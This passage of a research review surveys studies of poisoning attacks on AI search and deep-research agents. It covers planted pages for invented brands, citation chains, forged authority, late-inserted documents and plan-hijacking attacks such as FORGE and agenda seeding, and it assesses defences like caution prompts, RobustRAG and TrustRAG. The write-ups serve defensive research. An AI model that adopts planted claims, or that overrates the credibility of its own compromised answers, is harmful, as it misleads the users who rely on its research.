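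These figures probably overstate adoption. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, so a model that mentioned the answer to reject it would count as misled. Stronger models may do this more often, since they may be more likely to point out conflicts between sources.

### Tool results and plain text

Search results usually reach a model as a tool result, a message format for software output. If models give that format more weight than ordinary text, a planted claim gains credibility just by coming through the search tool. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested whether Claude Opus 5 does this, using an artificial task in which it had to report an item's assigned colour code, or abstain if the context gave it too little to go on. In most trials, the only record of the code was wrong.

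In the first study, the model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when that code appeared in a tool result, and in none of 22 trials when it appeared in an earlier statement attributed to the model. In a repeat four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24, respectively.

This apparent preference for tool results could have had another cause, because the two messages differed in other ways. The user had asked the model to retrieve a particular record, and the earlier statement was not that record. In a third study, Bronder therefore announced two records in advance, told the model to inspect both, and placed them together in the final message, one as a tool result and the other as plain text. The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it, and in all 60 when the plain text did.

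Presenting a record as material for the task was therefore enough, even without the special format, at least for one model on a task where nothing contradicted the record. The model could have abstained, but did so in at most 3 of those 120 trials.

A warning label did not help much either. In the first study, some tool results had extra fields marking the record as unchecked. The model still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. When the record was right, the model gave the correct code in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the extra fields. In these small samples, the label made the model abstain more often without preventing errors.

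In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool that returned the true code. The model used the tool in all 144 trials and never gave a wrong answer. A search agent has no such tool for most questions, because a second search may return another planted page.

### True evidence for a different question

A page can mislead a model without containing anything false. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (*Lazy Grounding*, 2026) altered benchmark questions slightly so that the correct answer changed. They added true documents about the altered question to the search results for the original one. In their example, a user asks which film officially won Best Picture, and the agent finds a page about the film first announced as the winner. An agent that gives that film as its answer has used true evidence for the wrong question, which the researchers call lazy grounding.

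Such a page contains no planted claim in the sense used here, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness. For example, a seller might publish an accurate page that closely matches a common query, even though the product fails one of the buyer's requirements. A checker that looked only for false statements would not flag the page.

The researchers tested three models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. For three benchmarks, they mixed the documents into Google results without publishing them. For the fourth, they added them to a fixed collection. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 pairings of model and benchmark. Tongyi DeepResearch had the largest fall, 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0% on the xbench benchmark. Accuracy rose in one pairing, from 43.0% to 52.3%, and the researchers describe a case in which Gemini 3 Flash used the nearby fact as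 a clue.

Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points on xbench. Snippets of the added documents appeared in all 100 runs the researchers examined for each model, but Tongyi opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs and Gemini in two. Models that see the same snippets can therefore differ greatly in how much of the misleading material they read.

In 9 of the 12 pairings, a model was more likely to give the nearby answer on questions it had got wrong without the added documents. This fits the pattern for restaurants and phones, since a model with no good answer of its own is easier to steer.

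The form of the evidence had a smaller effect. On one benchmark, Tongyi gave the nearby answer to 23% of questions when the document put it in a labelled answer field, and to 19% when the document stated the same fact in ordinary prose.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues also told GPT-5 mini to keep the question's requirements fixed and to work out exactly what each piece of evidence supported. It then gave the nearby answer in 14.3% of runs, down from 20.7%. Accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so avoiding the nearby answer did not usually lead the model to the right one.

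### Cautionary prompts and OpenClaw

Chen and colleagues gave three models a more general warning, with instructions to rank sources by quality, look for two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat web content as potentially hostile. They also ran the same models inside OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that surrounds a model with its own instructions and tools. Such software is often called a scaffold.

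| Attack success, all six attacks | No defence | Cautionary prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt helped all three models overall, but it did not protect Gemini 3 Flash against the chain of citations, which succeeded in 65.9% of cases without the prompt and 68.2% with it. Three pages by one author can look like the independent sources that the prompt requires.

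OpenClaw reduced the attack success rate on two models and slightly increased it on Gemini 3 Flash, though for attacks using forged authority Gemini's rate rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. Chen and colleagues did not identify which part of OpenClaw caused the increase. They also had to tell the models to search, because without that instruction Gemini searched in only 29% of cases and MiniMax in 0.3%. In ordinary use, OpenClaw might therefore reduce exposure because the model reads fewer web pages.

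Luo and Chen tried a similar warning and got the opposite result. Their prompt told models to downgrade or leave out unfamiliar brands that lacked independent backing. By their measure, Gemini 3 Flash was fooled 44% of the time with the warning, up from 13% without it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84% of the time, up from 40%. The rate rose by 24 percentage points on average for the six commercial models and fell by 3 for the six open-weights ones. They believe the warning draws the model's attention to a name it would otherwise have passed over.

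Another possible explanation is that Luo and Chen count a model as fooled if the fake name appears anywhere in its answer, even if the model obeyed the prompt and named the brand only to say it had left it out. They checked their main results for such cases and found that 99% of the counted answers placed the brand in the list of recommendations. They did not check the runs with the warning, where models are much more likely to reject a brand by name. Without that check, the increase is weak evidence that warning a model makes it easier to fool.

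The effect of a warning also depends on the model. In the fixed-collection tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, a sceptical prompt cut the denial attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 69% to 19% for GPT-5.2, but only from 89% to 86% for Mistral 7B.

More reasoning does not reliably protect a model from planted claims. When Luo and Chen switched off reasoning in two small models, the rate at which the fake brand appeared fell from 56.9% to 38.7% on Qwen3.5-9B and from 80.4% to 71.6% on GLM-4.6V-Flash. The size of the effect is uncertain, since Qwen3.5-9B's rate in the main experiment was 45.8%. But among the open-weights models, reasoning was longest in runs where the model identified the brand as fake and rejected it, with a median of about 8,000 characters, compared with 1,400 in runs where it accepted the brand. Longer reasoning may have helped the model detect the fake, or a model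 already treating the brand as suspect may have written more.

A system also cannot rely on the model to review its own answer. In SearchGEO's consumer-technology cases, models rated the credibility of their own compromised answers at 0.61 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. An outside judge with no information about the attack rated the same answers at 0.30. When models had resisted the attack, the two ratings of their answers differed by only 0.05.

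### The same models on two tests

Four models appear in both SearchGEO and Luo and Chen's benchmark. The last two columns below show averages across the three product categories (phones, skincare and restaurants) that Luo and Chen tested in both Chinese and English.

| Model | Chen and colleagues, all attacks | Luo and Chen, Chinese, all categories | Luo and Chen, Chinese, three categories | Luo and Chen, English, three categories |
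|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 49.8% | 67% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 51.6% | 56% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 40.4% | 47% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 13.3% | 22% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the 13 models in SearchGEO, yet it recommended the fake brand in half of Luo and Chen's Chinese cases. Gemini 3 Flash went from the most vulnerable model in SearchGEO to the most resistant in Luo and Chen's Chinese cases. Language seems to explain much of this reversal, because in English both Gemini models were again more vulnerable than Claude. But the English figures come from only 30 answers per model, and language does not explain why Claude's rate was 47% on one test and zero on the other.

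Several other differences could explain that gap. SearchGEO let the model search again, while Luo and Chen supplied ten pages and asked for recommendations directly. SearchGEO's planted pages were new and came from unfamiliar addresses, while Luo and Chen's were real pages with one name changed. Chen and colleagues report that Claude flagged planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the other results. A genuine page with one name changed has fewer signs of coordination.

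Scores also depended heavily on the form of the attack within a single benchmark. GPT-5.4 never recommended the fake brand when Luo and Chen inserted a promotional paragraph into otherwise unchanged pages, but it did in 69% of cases when they replaced the whole text with a fake review. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, recommended the fake brand less often with a full fake review (24%) than when only the name was changed (47%).

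None of the 264 attack attempts on Claude in SearchGEO succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 1% on attacks of that kind. Chen and colleagues also used the same attack texts on every model, whereas a real attacker could revise a page that had failed.

An attack can also influence an answer without producing a recommendation. Chen and colleagues scored how far each answer moved from the reference answer towards the attacker's aim, compared with the same model's clean answer. The chain of citations caused a marked shift in 15.0% of answers that did not recommend the product. The rate was below 3% for the hidden-text and snippet attacks, which may be ordinary variation between runs. Claude's rate across all attacks was similar, at 3.0%, so it is not good evidence of hidden influence.

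GPT-5.4-mini's low attack success rate of 0.8% may have a different cause from Claude's. It averaged only 1.36 searches per question, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied mainly on what it had learned in training. Searching little does not protect a model by itself, since MiniMax M2.7 searched even less and had an attack success rate of 17.4%. If GPT-5.4-mini resisted because it already knew the established products, it should do worse on newer subjects. In a separate test on add-ons for AI agents, it did recommend almost every invented one.

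## How a false claim survives a long research run

A search agent that keeps searching after reading a planted claim may find honest pages that contradict the claim, but it may also find more pages by the same attacker. Bi and colleagues built the HAE-GEO benchmark to record what happens between an agent's first encounter with an invented brand and its final answer.

The agents search a fixed collection of 72,039 real web pages about eight kinds of product or service, such as sunscreen, power banks and travel agencies. The researchers add 770 poisoned pages that promote 154 invented brands, with five pages per brand. A search returns only the titles, addresses and dates of ten pages, so the agent has to open a page to read it. It must answer within ten rounds, each of which can include several searches.

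Ten agents answered the same 120 questions in Chinese, once without poisoned pages and once with poisoned pages at each of three levels of apparent credibility. At level 1, a personal post or community page simply asserts that the brand is good. At level 2, the same claim appears in a guide, ranking or review that also contains some true information. At level 3, several plausible pages seem to confirm it with ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback. The levels differ only in presentation, with the brand, the claim and the number of poisoned pages kept the same.

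Bi and colleagues sort what each agent does into five states:

- **Exposure:** a search result or an opened page from the attacker shows the agent the invented brand.
- **Adoption:** before its final answer, the agent writes something that treats the brand as a candidate or accepts a claim in its favour.
- **Verification:** the agent searches for independent evidence about the brand, then opens a page from another source that tells it something new.
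- **Recovery:** an agent that had adopted the brand verifies it afterwards and does not recommend it.
- **Endorsement:** the final answer presents the brand favourably, even if it only calls it worth considering.

The main measure is the fooled rate:

fooled rate = exposed runs that end in endorsement / all exposed runs

It doesn't report how often the agents came across the planted pages. The published percentages are consistent with this happening in about 60 runs for each model at each level, or half of the 120 questions, so each rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

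### The caution prompt

Bi and colleagues ran every test with both a standard prompt and a caution prompt. The caution prompt adds a warning that search results may include paid articles and fake reviews, and that a high rank does not make a page credible. It instructs the agent to check unfamiliar brands against company records and independent sources. If the evidence is weak or conflicting, the agent should admit the uncertainty and give conservative advice, which is a mild form of abstention.

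| Fooled rate (%), standard → caution prompt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 → 17.2 | 38.6 → 19.6 | 51.6 → 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 → 33.3 | 47.6 → 49.2 | 46.8 → 42.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5 → 10.9 | 32.3 → 24.2 | 35.9 → 18.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6 → 25.0 | 45.2 → 24.6 | 31.7 → 23.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.9 → 18.8 | 37.7 → 30.6 | 43.8 → 37.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 43.8 → 29.7 | 37.7 → 35.0 | 40.3 → 38.1 |
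| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.1 → 26.6 | 67.7 → 36.7 | 64.5 → 48.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 → 34.4 | 50.0 → 47.6 | 60.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.7 → 35.5 | 59.3 → 42.6 | 69.4 → 60.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4 → 54.7 | 63.8 → 51.7 | 65.1 → 46.8 |

With the standard prompt, the average fooled rate rose from 43% at level 1 to 51% at level 3, although some models did not follow this order. The caution prompt helped Claude Opus 4.8 considerably, but level 3 pages still fooled it about as often as level 1 pages had without the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed, and its increase at level 2 probably came from a single answer.

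With the caution prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol became more critical of the evidence, but its fooled rate stayed about the same. A judge model, GPT-5.5, scored each run from 0 to 2 on whether the agent recognised that the evidence for the brand was suspect, and Sol's average rose from 1.09 to 1.55. An agent can apparently get better at describing what is wrong with the evidence without becoming less likely to recommend the brand.

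Across the ten models, the average recognition score under the standard prompt fell from 1.02 at level 1 to 0.33 at level 3. Bi and colleagues call this the corroboration trap, because the agents find false evidence harder to dismiss when several pages seem to confirm it.

### Whether more searching helps

To isolate the effect of repeated searching, Bi and colleagues gave Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B a single search that returned the full text of the top pages, then required an answer. With either prompt, both models endorsed more invented brands this way than when they could search and open pages for themselves. The difference held when the researchers compared only the questions on which a model had read about the brand in both setups, so it did not come simply from avoiding poisoned pages.

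But the recognition scores barely changed. Perhaps further searching turns up more real brands, which push the invented one off the list without the agent noticing anything wrong with it. If so, the protection would be weaker for a product with few real competitors.

The caution prompt raised the share of exposed runs with a successful verification from about 2% to 17%. That share was almost identical at all three levels, but endorsement with the prompt rose from 28.6% at level 1 to 36.3% at level 2 and 38.6% at level 3. Less verification therefore doesn't explain why the agents were fooled more often at the higher levels.

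The 17% probably understates how often the agents checked. The verification measure does not count a search that finds no independent page about the brand, even though finding nothing is a good reason to suspect that a brand is invented.

Only 23 runs involved an agent that first adopted the brand and then verified it. The agent recovered in 17 of them (9 of 11 at level 1, 6 of 9 at level 2 and 2 of 3 at level 3). These numbers are too small to compare the levels, but they suggest that agents often recover when they find independent evidence. This differs from the claim in the paper's abstract that the prompt rarely turns verification into recovery. Some cases may be missing, since GPT-5.6 Sol's records contain no text before the final answer that could show adoption.

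Explicit reasoning also lowered the fooled rates of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, by 9 to 20 points. Luo and Chen found the reverse for two small models in their product benchmark, but those models could not search. Reasoning may help more when a model can search to check a claim, though neither study tested this explanation.

### What the caution costs

The caution prompt added an average of 1.82 calls (searches or page reads) per question and raised token use by 24.5%, with increases ranging from 8.6% for GLM-5.2 to 52.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. MiniMax M3 had the largest increase in calls, at 3.29 per question, but its fooled rate fell by only about two or three points at levels 2 and 3.

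A separate GPT-5.5 judge scored how useful each answer was, again from 0 to 2. With poisoned pages in the collection, the caution prompt lowered this score for all ten models, by 0.01 to 0.27 points. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest drop, from 1.69 to 1.42.

The real loss of usefulness may be smaller. The judge was not told which brands were invented, so it could count a fake brand as a helpful suggestion and lower an answer's score for leaving it out. Every model also scored higher with poisoned pages than without them, under both prompts, which suggests the judge was not rewarding only sound advice. On the clean collection, the caution prompt lowered usefulness for five models, raised it for four and left one unchanged.

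### Claims that arrive just before the report

A deep-research agent has more steps between reading a page and finishing its report, so a false claim has more chances to drop out. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps. Its framework, MisKnow-Agent, takes a research task and writes documents that support one false conclusion. In one example, the task is a question about modelling catalysts, and the documents describe a software feature that does not exist, with an invented review and adoption statistics.

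The researchers used 100 research tasks and checked by hand that every target conclusion was false. For each task, the framework wrote documents in four styles, attributed to institutions at three levels of authority. Five models with web search then checked each document. If any model classified it as true, the framework rewrote it and the models checked it again. The final set contained 5,933 documents that all five models had classified as misleading.

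Zhu and colleagues mixed these documents into live Google results without publishing them. They tested two open-source research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if the report endorsed it.

No report reached the false conclusion without planted documents, but on average 54.7% did when there was one. Two to five planted documents raised the rate only slightly further, to between 58% and 61%.

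The timing of the documents mattered much more than their rank in the search results. Average adoption was 40.5% when they appeared in the first search results, 44.2% when they could appear in later searches, and 85.5% when they were added to the final search results, just before the agent wrote its report. Adoption stayed between 64.5% and 66.2% whatever their rank.

Further research after exposure therefore seems to weaken a false claim, but the claim still survived in about two-fifths of the reports when the agent met it at the start. The comparison with the middle of the run is less reliable because the documents appeared there only if they matched a later search, so some agents may never have retrieved them. A real attacker also can't choose which search will be an agent's last.

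WebThinker resisted early exposure better than DeerFlow, adopting the false conclusion in 27.7% of reports compared with DeerFlow's 53.3%. WebThinker compresses what it reads and drafts the report section by section, which may remove some false claims. Its advantage disappeared when the documents arrived at the end, where it adopted the conclusion in 87.7% of reports and DeerFlow did so in 83.3%.

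With the model Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow adopted the planted conclusion on 76% of tasks and WebThinker on 55%, mostly because DeerFlow retrieved planted documents more often. It retrieved one on 94% of tasks, compared with 72% for WebThinker. When the systems did retrieve one, they adopted its conclusion at similar rates, 80.9% for DeerFlow and 76.4% for WebThinker.

### Documents the models had already flagged

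Three of the five models that had checked the documents also ran the research systems. Each had classified every document as misleading when asked to check it, but the reports it produced when running a research system often adopted the documents' conclusions.

The checker has advantages that a research agent lacks. It examines one document, is asked whether that document is true, and searches a web that doesn't contain the planted documents. A research agent has to combine many sources, and its searches can return more documents by the same attacker. The selection process also kept only documents that all five checkers could recognise. The result shows that a model can fail to use a skill it has, but not that it would recognise every planted document if asked.

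Zhu and colleagues tested two ways to bring that skill into the research process, both on DeerFlow. The first was a prompt that told the agent to treat claims as unverified until primary or independent sources supported them, and to qualify or omit claims without that support. The second was another agent that searched for evidence on each important claim in the finished report, then kept, corrected, qualified or removed the claim.

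Without either defence, the three models adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports. The prompt reduced this to 37–57%, and the second agent to 20–58%. Using both cut adoption to 15% for one model. For Intern-S1-Pro, however, adoption was 62% with both, higher than with the prompt alone (57%) or the second agent alone (58%). The second agent searched the same poisoned results as the first, so it could find the planted documents again and treat them as confirmation.

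Zhu and colleagues also tested Gemini Deep Research, but supplied the documents as local sources because they could not alter its web results. Given three documents in the style of research papers, it adopted their conclusion in 54% of reports when the documents came from institutions with high apparent authority, and in 8% when they came from sources with low authority. The rates could be higher or lower for pages that Gemini finds through its own web search.

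### Research plans that follow the attacker

In the MisKnow-Agent tests, the false claim answers the user's question directly. A planted document can also change which questions the agent investigates, as in Pan and colleagues' *FORGE* attack (not Luo and Chen's benchmark of the same name).

The research system in these experiments, gpt-researcher, starts with a search and uses the results to divide the user's question into smaller ones. It researches each smaller question, writes partial reports, and may use those reports to plan another round. If planted documents appear in the first search, some of the smaller questions may concern the attacker's topic. Searches on those questions then return more of the attacker's documents.

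Pan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about the state of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted documents claim that mainstream magnetic fusion has failed and that a rival approach, sonofusion, is taking over. The agent then generates a question about sonofusion, which the user never mentioned. Each planted document supports one step of this story and cites the others, so together they look like several sources reaching the same conclusion.

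A yes-or-no success rate would not show how much of a long report the attacker had influenced, so Pan and colleagues use a weighted measure called PRISM. A model extracts 30 claims from the report and marks those that match claims in the planted documents:

PRISM = total weight of matching claims / total weight of all 30 claims

The weights run from 4 for a simple factual claim to 8 for a claim that frames the whole topic. The researchers chose them themselves and did not calibrate them against the effect on readers. A PRISM score is also not an adoption rate, so it can't be compared directly with the figures from MisKnow-Agent.

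The tests covered 25 questions, with up to five planted documents each, and used models from 2024 and 2025. The planted documents competed with real search results for a fixed number of places. With five planted documents, the average PRISM score was 26.4%, or about eight of the 30 claims if all had equal weight. Questions about future trends were the most vulnerable, at 35.1%, and questions comparing methods were the least vulnerable, at 14.2%.

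Deeper research did not remove the attacker's claims. With three planted documents, the score stayed between 13% and 16% as the researchers increased planning rounds from one to four. But short runs tended to repeat the attacker's framing of the topic, while longer ones stated the planted claims as plain facts, which a reader may find harder to notice.

To separate the plan from the evidence, Pan and colleagues took the lists of smaller questions from earlier runs and reused them with different numbers of planted documents:

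| PRISM score | One planted document during research | Five planted documents during research |
|---|---|---|
| Plan from a run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Plan from a run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the first plan, four extra documents had no effect, presumably because few of the agent's searches were about the attacker's topic. Changing the plan alone raised the score by nearly nine points. Small differences in this table mean little, since the combination that scored 29.5% here scored 26.4% in the main experiment.

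### Keeping the original question in view

Pan and colleagues' defence, Root Query Anchoring, puts the user's original question back into the prompt whenever the agent plans new questions or extracts findings. On a subset of 10 questions, it reduced the PRISM score from 38.5% to 18.3%, while the best of three other defences reduced it to 23.9%. Root Query Anchoring also raised a score for report quality from 0.50 to 0.62, perhaps because the reports stayed closer to what the user asked.

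The researchers measured quality only during attacks, so the result does not show what anchoring does to ordinary research. An agent often has good reason to follow a lead that the user did not mention, as Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, point out. (These are not the Luo and Chen of the product benchmark.)

Anchoring also fails when the attacker's topic fits the original question, as Luo and colleagues found when they tested an attack called agenda seeding. In this attack, the planted pages introduce an invented measure for comparing products. An agent that adopts the measure judges the candidates by the attacker's criterion while staying on the subject the user asked about. Across 3,520 runs in an offline test environment, the attack made the chosen target the top recommendation in 16 to 28% of reports. A prompt asking the agent to verify its evidence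 made the reports less useful.

Ordinary promotional pages and hidden commands had almost no effect in the same environment with the same number of planted pages. Luo and colleagues also describe an earlier attack, Breadcrumbing, based on the observation that an agent's follow-up searches often dilute the effect of a single planted page. The attacker adds one entry to the results of every search, so each attempt to check the claim returns another page supporting it. To do this, the attacker must be able to control the search results.

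### Traps that use up the search

More searching helps only if it leads the agent to useful sources. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on stored data, without live web search. One put false passages among the evidence for a claim the agent had to judge. The other added fake papers to a collection of 9,878 real ones. The fake papers cited each other in a loop, so an agent that followed the references could use up its ten tool calls without learning anything.

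For the false passages, Zhan and colleagues report a drift rate, which is the share of the agent's verdicts that were wrong. It excludes abstentions, so it is the same measure as risk on answered questions. Across five older models, the drift rate was 7.9% without an attack, 40.2% when one of ten passages was false, and 57.9% when five were. The first false passage caused most of the harm, much as one planted document did in the MisKnow-Agent tests.

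Writing style had an effect in both studies, but the effect differed. False passages in a plain news style misled Zhan and colleagues' agents more often (54.8%) than formal passages full of citations (42.4%). Zhu and colleagues, however, found documents that looked like research papers more persuasive than news articles. Informal posts or rumours were least effective in both studies.

Cautious wording may also count against honest sources. The agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims phrased with hedges such as "results suggest", compared with 6.8% of the same claims phrased confidently. This finding is tentative because the percentages represent only roughly ten and five claims.

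Zhan and colleagues' results do not support the claim in their abstract that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. Among the five older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest drift rate and the second-lowest rate of entering traps, while Qwen2.5-72B was the worst on both. Llama 3 70B had the lowest trap rate, 5.6%, but this is weak evidence of resistance because the model followed references in only 8 of 450 runs and entered the trap in 7 of those 8.

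The researchers repeated both tests on newer models, with half of the passages false:

| Model | Wrong verdicts (drift rate) | Runs that entered a trap | Steps spent on fake papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |

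The two models with the lowest drift rates also entered the fewest traps, again the opposite of a trade-off. The body of the paper makes the more modest claim that success against one attack does not predict success against the other. Statistical models trained on the features of one attack scored only 0.55 and 0.58 when predicting the outcome of the other, where 0.5 is chance. Some individual results fit this claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the fewest wrong verdicts of the five models but still entered more than half of the traps, so a test that used only false passages would have missed much of its weakness.

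## Filtering and checking sources before the answer

A system can try to remove planted text, or limit its influence, before it writes an answer. Most of these defences aim to let the system answer every question, so any planted text they miss can affect what the user is told. Each defence relies on some difference between planted and genuine text, and an attacker who can remove that difference can evade it.

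### Blocking sites where anyone can post

The simplest defence against an attacker who edits forum threads is to ignore forums. Zhang and colleagues gave Co-STORM a blocklist of eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran their 176 questions with and without it. Attacks through those platforms fail when the blocklist is on, because the agent never receives the altered page, so the experiment measured the drawbacks of blocking.

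Co-STORM did not search more to replace the lost pages. It retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question, down from 12.5, and its reports contained 12.9 citations instead of 14.9. A judge model's average score for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although the paper's abstract says that blocking degrades the reports. Zhang and colleagues argue that such scores barely reflect what forums contribute, such as first-hand experience. They did not measure this, but it is plausible, since someone trying to cancel a contract may learn more from a customer who managed it than from the company's help page.

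Blocking works only if the attacker publishes nowhere but the listed sites. Germain put his hot-dog ranking on his own website, which no list of forums would cover. On an obscure subject, the blocked forums may also hold the only honest pages, and removing them would leave a planted page with less competition.

### Looking for unusual text

Some attacks on fixed collections use software to optimise the wording of a passage, which tends to produce strange strings of words. A filter can catch these by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text.

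Zhang and colleagues tested three detectors of this type on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 honest snippets of similar length. The planted snippets were less surprising on average, so a filter that discards surprising text would remove honest forum posts and keep the attacker's. Reversing the filter would not help much, because even the best detector rated the planted snippet as more fluent in only 67.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

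A language model could instead read each snippet and judge whether it looks manipulative. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this would increase the number of model calls by 33 to 61%, or by 7 to 11% if the model screened only user-generated pages. They did not measure how well it would work.

They also checked the finished reports for signs of manipulation by comparing each successfully poisoned report with the clean report on the same question. They found the two more alike than clean reports on different questions about the same topic (0.857 against 0.723 for Co-STORM, where 1 means identical), and concluded that checking outputs this way is ineffective. But reports on different questions should differ anyway, so two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline. A more basic problem is that a system under attack has no clean report to compare with.

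### Answering from each passage separately

In ordinary RAG, all the retrieved passages go into one prompt, where a planted passage can change how the model reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which avoids this by having the model answer from each passage separately. It then combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any one passage. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote. For short answers, it counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword and has the model write a final answer using only the common keywords. For longer texts, it adds up the model's probabilities for each next word across the passages.

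The vote comes with a guarantee. If the attacker controls at most m of the retrieved passages, the result cannot change as long as

votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > m

where only the honest passages' votes count. The attacker can give the runner-up m extra votes, but cannot take any away from the leader.

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages to find out which of four bracelets has the longest battery life, and an attacker wrote two of them. Of the eight honest passages, five name bracelet A, two name bracelet B and one doesn't name any. A's lead of three is larger than the number of planted passages, so A wins by five votes to four even if both planted passages name B. If a third planted passage replaces the honest one that didn't name a bracelet, B can reach five votes and tie, so A is no longer guaranteed to win.

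Xiang and colleagues calculated how often RobustRAG is guaranteed to answer correctly when one of ten passages is poisoned, whatever the attacker writes in it. They used passages retrieved with Google and two small, now old models. The guarantee covered 69 to 71% of questions in a multiple-choice set, 31 to 38% when questions from the same source required short answers, and 26 to 36% on Natural Questions. They also tested planted claims, which succeeded in 37 to 86% of cases without the defence and in at most 15% with it.

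The guarantee requires useful honest passages to outnumber poisoned ones, and in these tests it disappeared once five of the ten passages were poisoned. An attacker who publishes several pages that agree, as in the Apollo-9 campaign, is trying to stop honest passages from outnumbering poisoned ones. Reading passages separately also makes it harder to combine facts from different pages. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that did not require combining facts in this way, but comparing bracelets often does.

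RobustRAG uses abstention internally, but in a way that can help the attacker. When a passage contains nothing relevant, the model outputs "I don't know" and the system leaves that passage out of the count. In the short-answer setting, the system keeps a keyword if it appears in at least min(0.2n, 3) answers, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. If someone asks about the Apollo-9 and only one of ten passages mentions it, a planted one, then n is 1, the threshold is 0.2, and one answer is enough to keep the planted claim. The system ignores the other nine passages, although the absence of the Apollo-9 from them would be a good reason to abstain.

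### Clustering documents and consulting memory

In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed a two-stage defence that could also work when most of the documents are planted.

In the clean-retrieval stage, the system sorts the embeddings of the retrieved documents into two clusters. An attacker who generates several documents for one question tends to produce near-copies, which form a tight cluster that the system can discard. Before discarding a cluster, the system checks how much wording its documents share. If they share little, the cluster probably contains legitimate documents and a single planted one, so the system keeps them all.

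In the conflict-resolution stage, the model writes out relevant information it learned in training. It compares this with the remaining documents, groups the information that agrees, and drops whatever it classifies as irrelevant or malicious. It then answers from its training or from the documents, whichever it rates as more reliable.

Zhou and colleagues tested the defences against PoisonedRAG, using Llama 3.1 8B and a fixed collection. These are the attack success rates on Natural Questions:

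| Share of documents poisoned | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 27% | 46% | 63% | 75% | 83% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 50% | 2% | 3% | 19% | 6% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 9% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Clustering does little against a single planted document, which TrustRAG leaves to the next stage by design. When every document was poisoned, the full system still answered 83% of the questions correctly, so it must have relied on what the model learned in training. TrustRAG therefore offers the most protection on questions the model could have answered without searching. The model learned nothing about the Apollo-9 in training that could contradict the fabricated reviews.

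Clustering relies on planted documents resembling each other. Zhou and colleagues tested the defence against planted documents that varied in style and reasoning, and the attack success rate stayed between 1% and 9% on another model. But those rates are for both stages together, so memory may have made up for weaker clustering.

TrustRAG's reliance on the model's memory is easier to attack. CorruptRAG plants text describing the accepted answer as outdated, a claim the model cannot check from memory. Zhou and colleagues did not test TrustRAG against this attack.

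When the documents look unreliable, TrustRAG answers from memory instead of abstaining. Zhou and colleagues chose this design to keep accuracy high and avoid excessive refusals, but it means the system has to answer even when neither its memory nor the documents are reliable.

### Checking claims against further evidence

An agent can also look for evidence beyond the documents it has already found. Schlichtkrull proposes borrowing the methods of automated fact-checking. The agent would choose which claims are worth checking, search for evidence for and against them, investigate who published them, decide what to believe, and explain that decision to the user. The choice of claims matters because each check takes time and money. A database of earlier fact-checks could save effort on recurring rumours, though it would not cover claims about a newly invented product.

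Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 simulated cases in which a search had returned a malicious document and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary. Without a fact-check or a warning about the source, the models included the document in 62 to 98% of cases. A fact-check reduced this range to 3 to 77%, a warning to 0 to 50%, and both together to 0 to 32%. GPT-4.1's rate, for example, fell from 90% to 45% with the fact-check, 25% with the warning and 7% with both.

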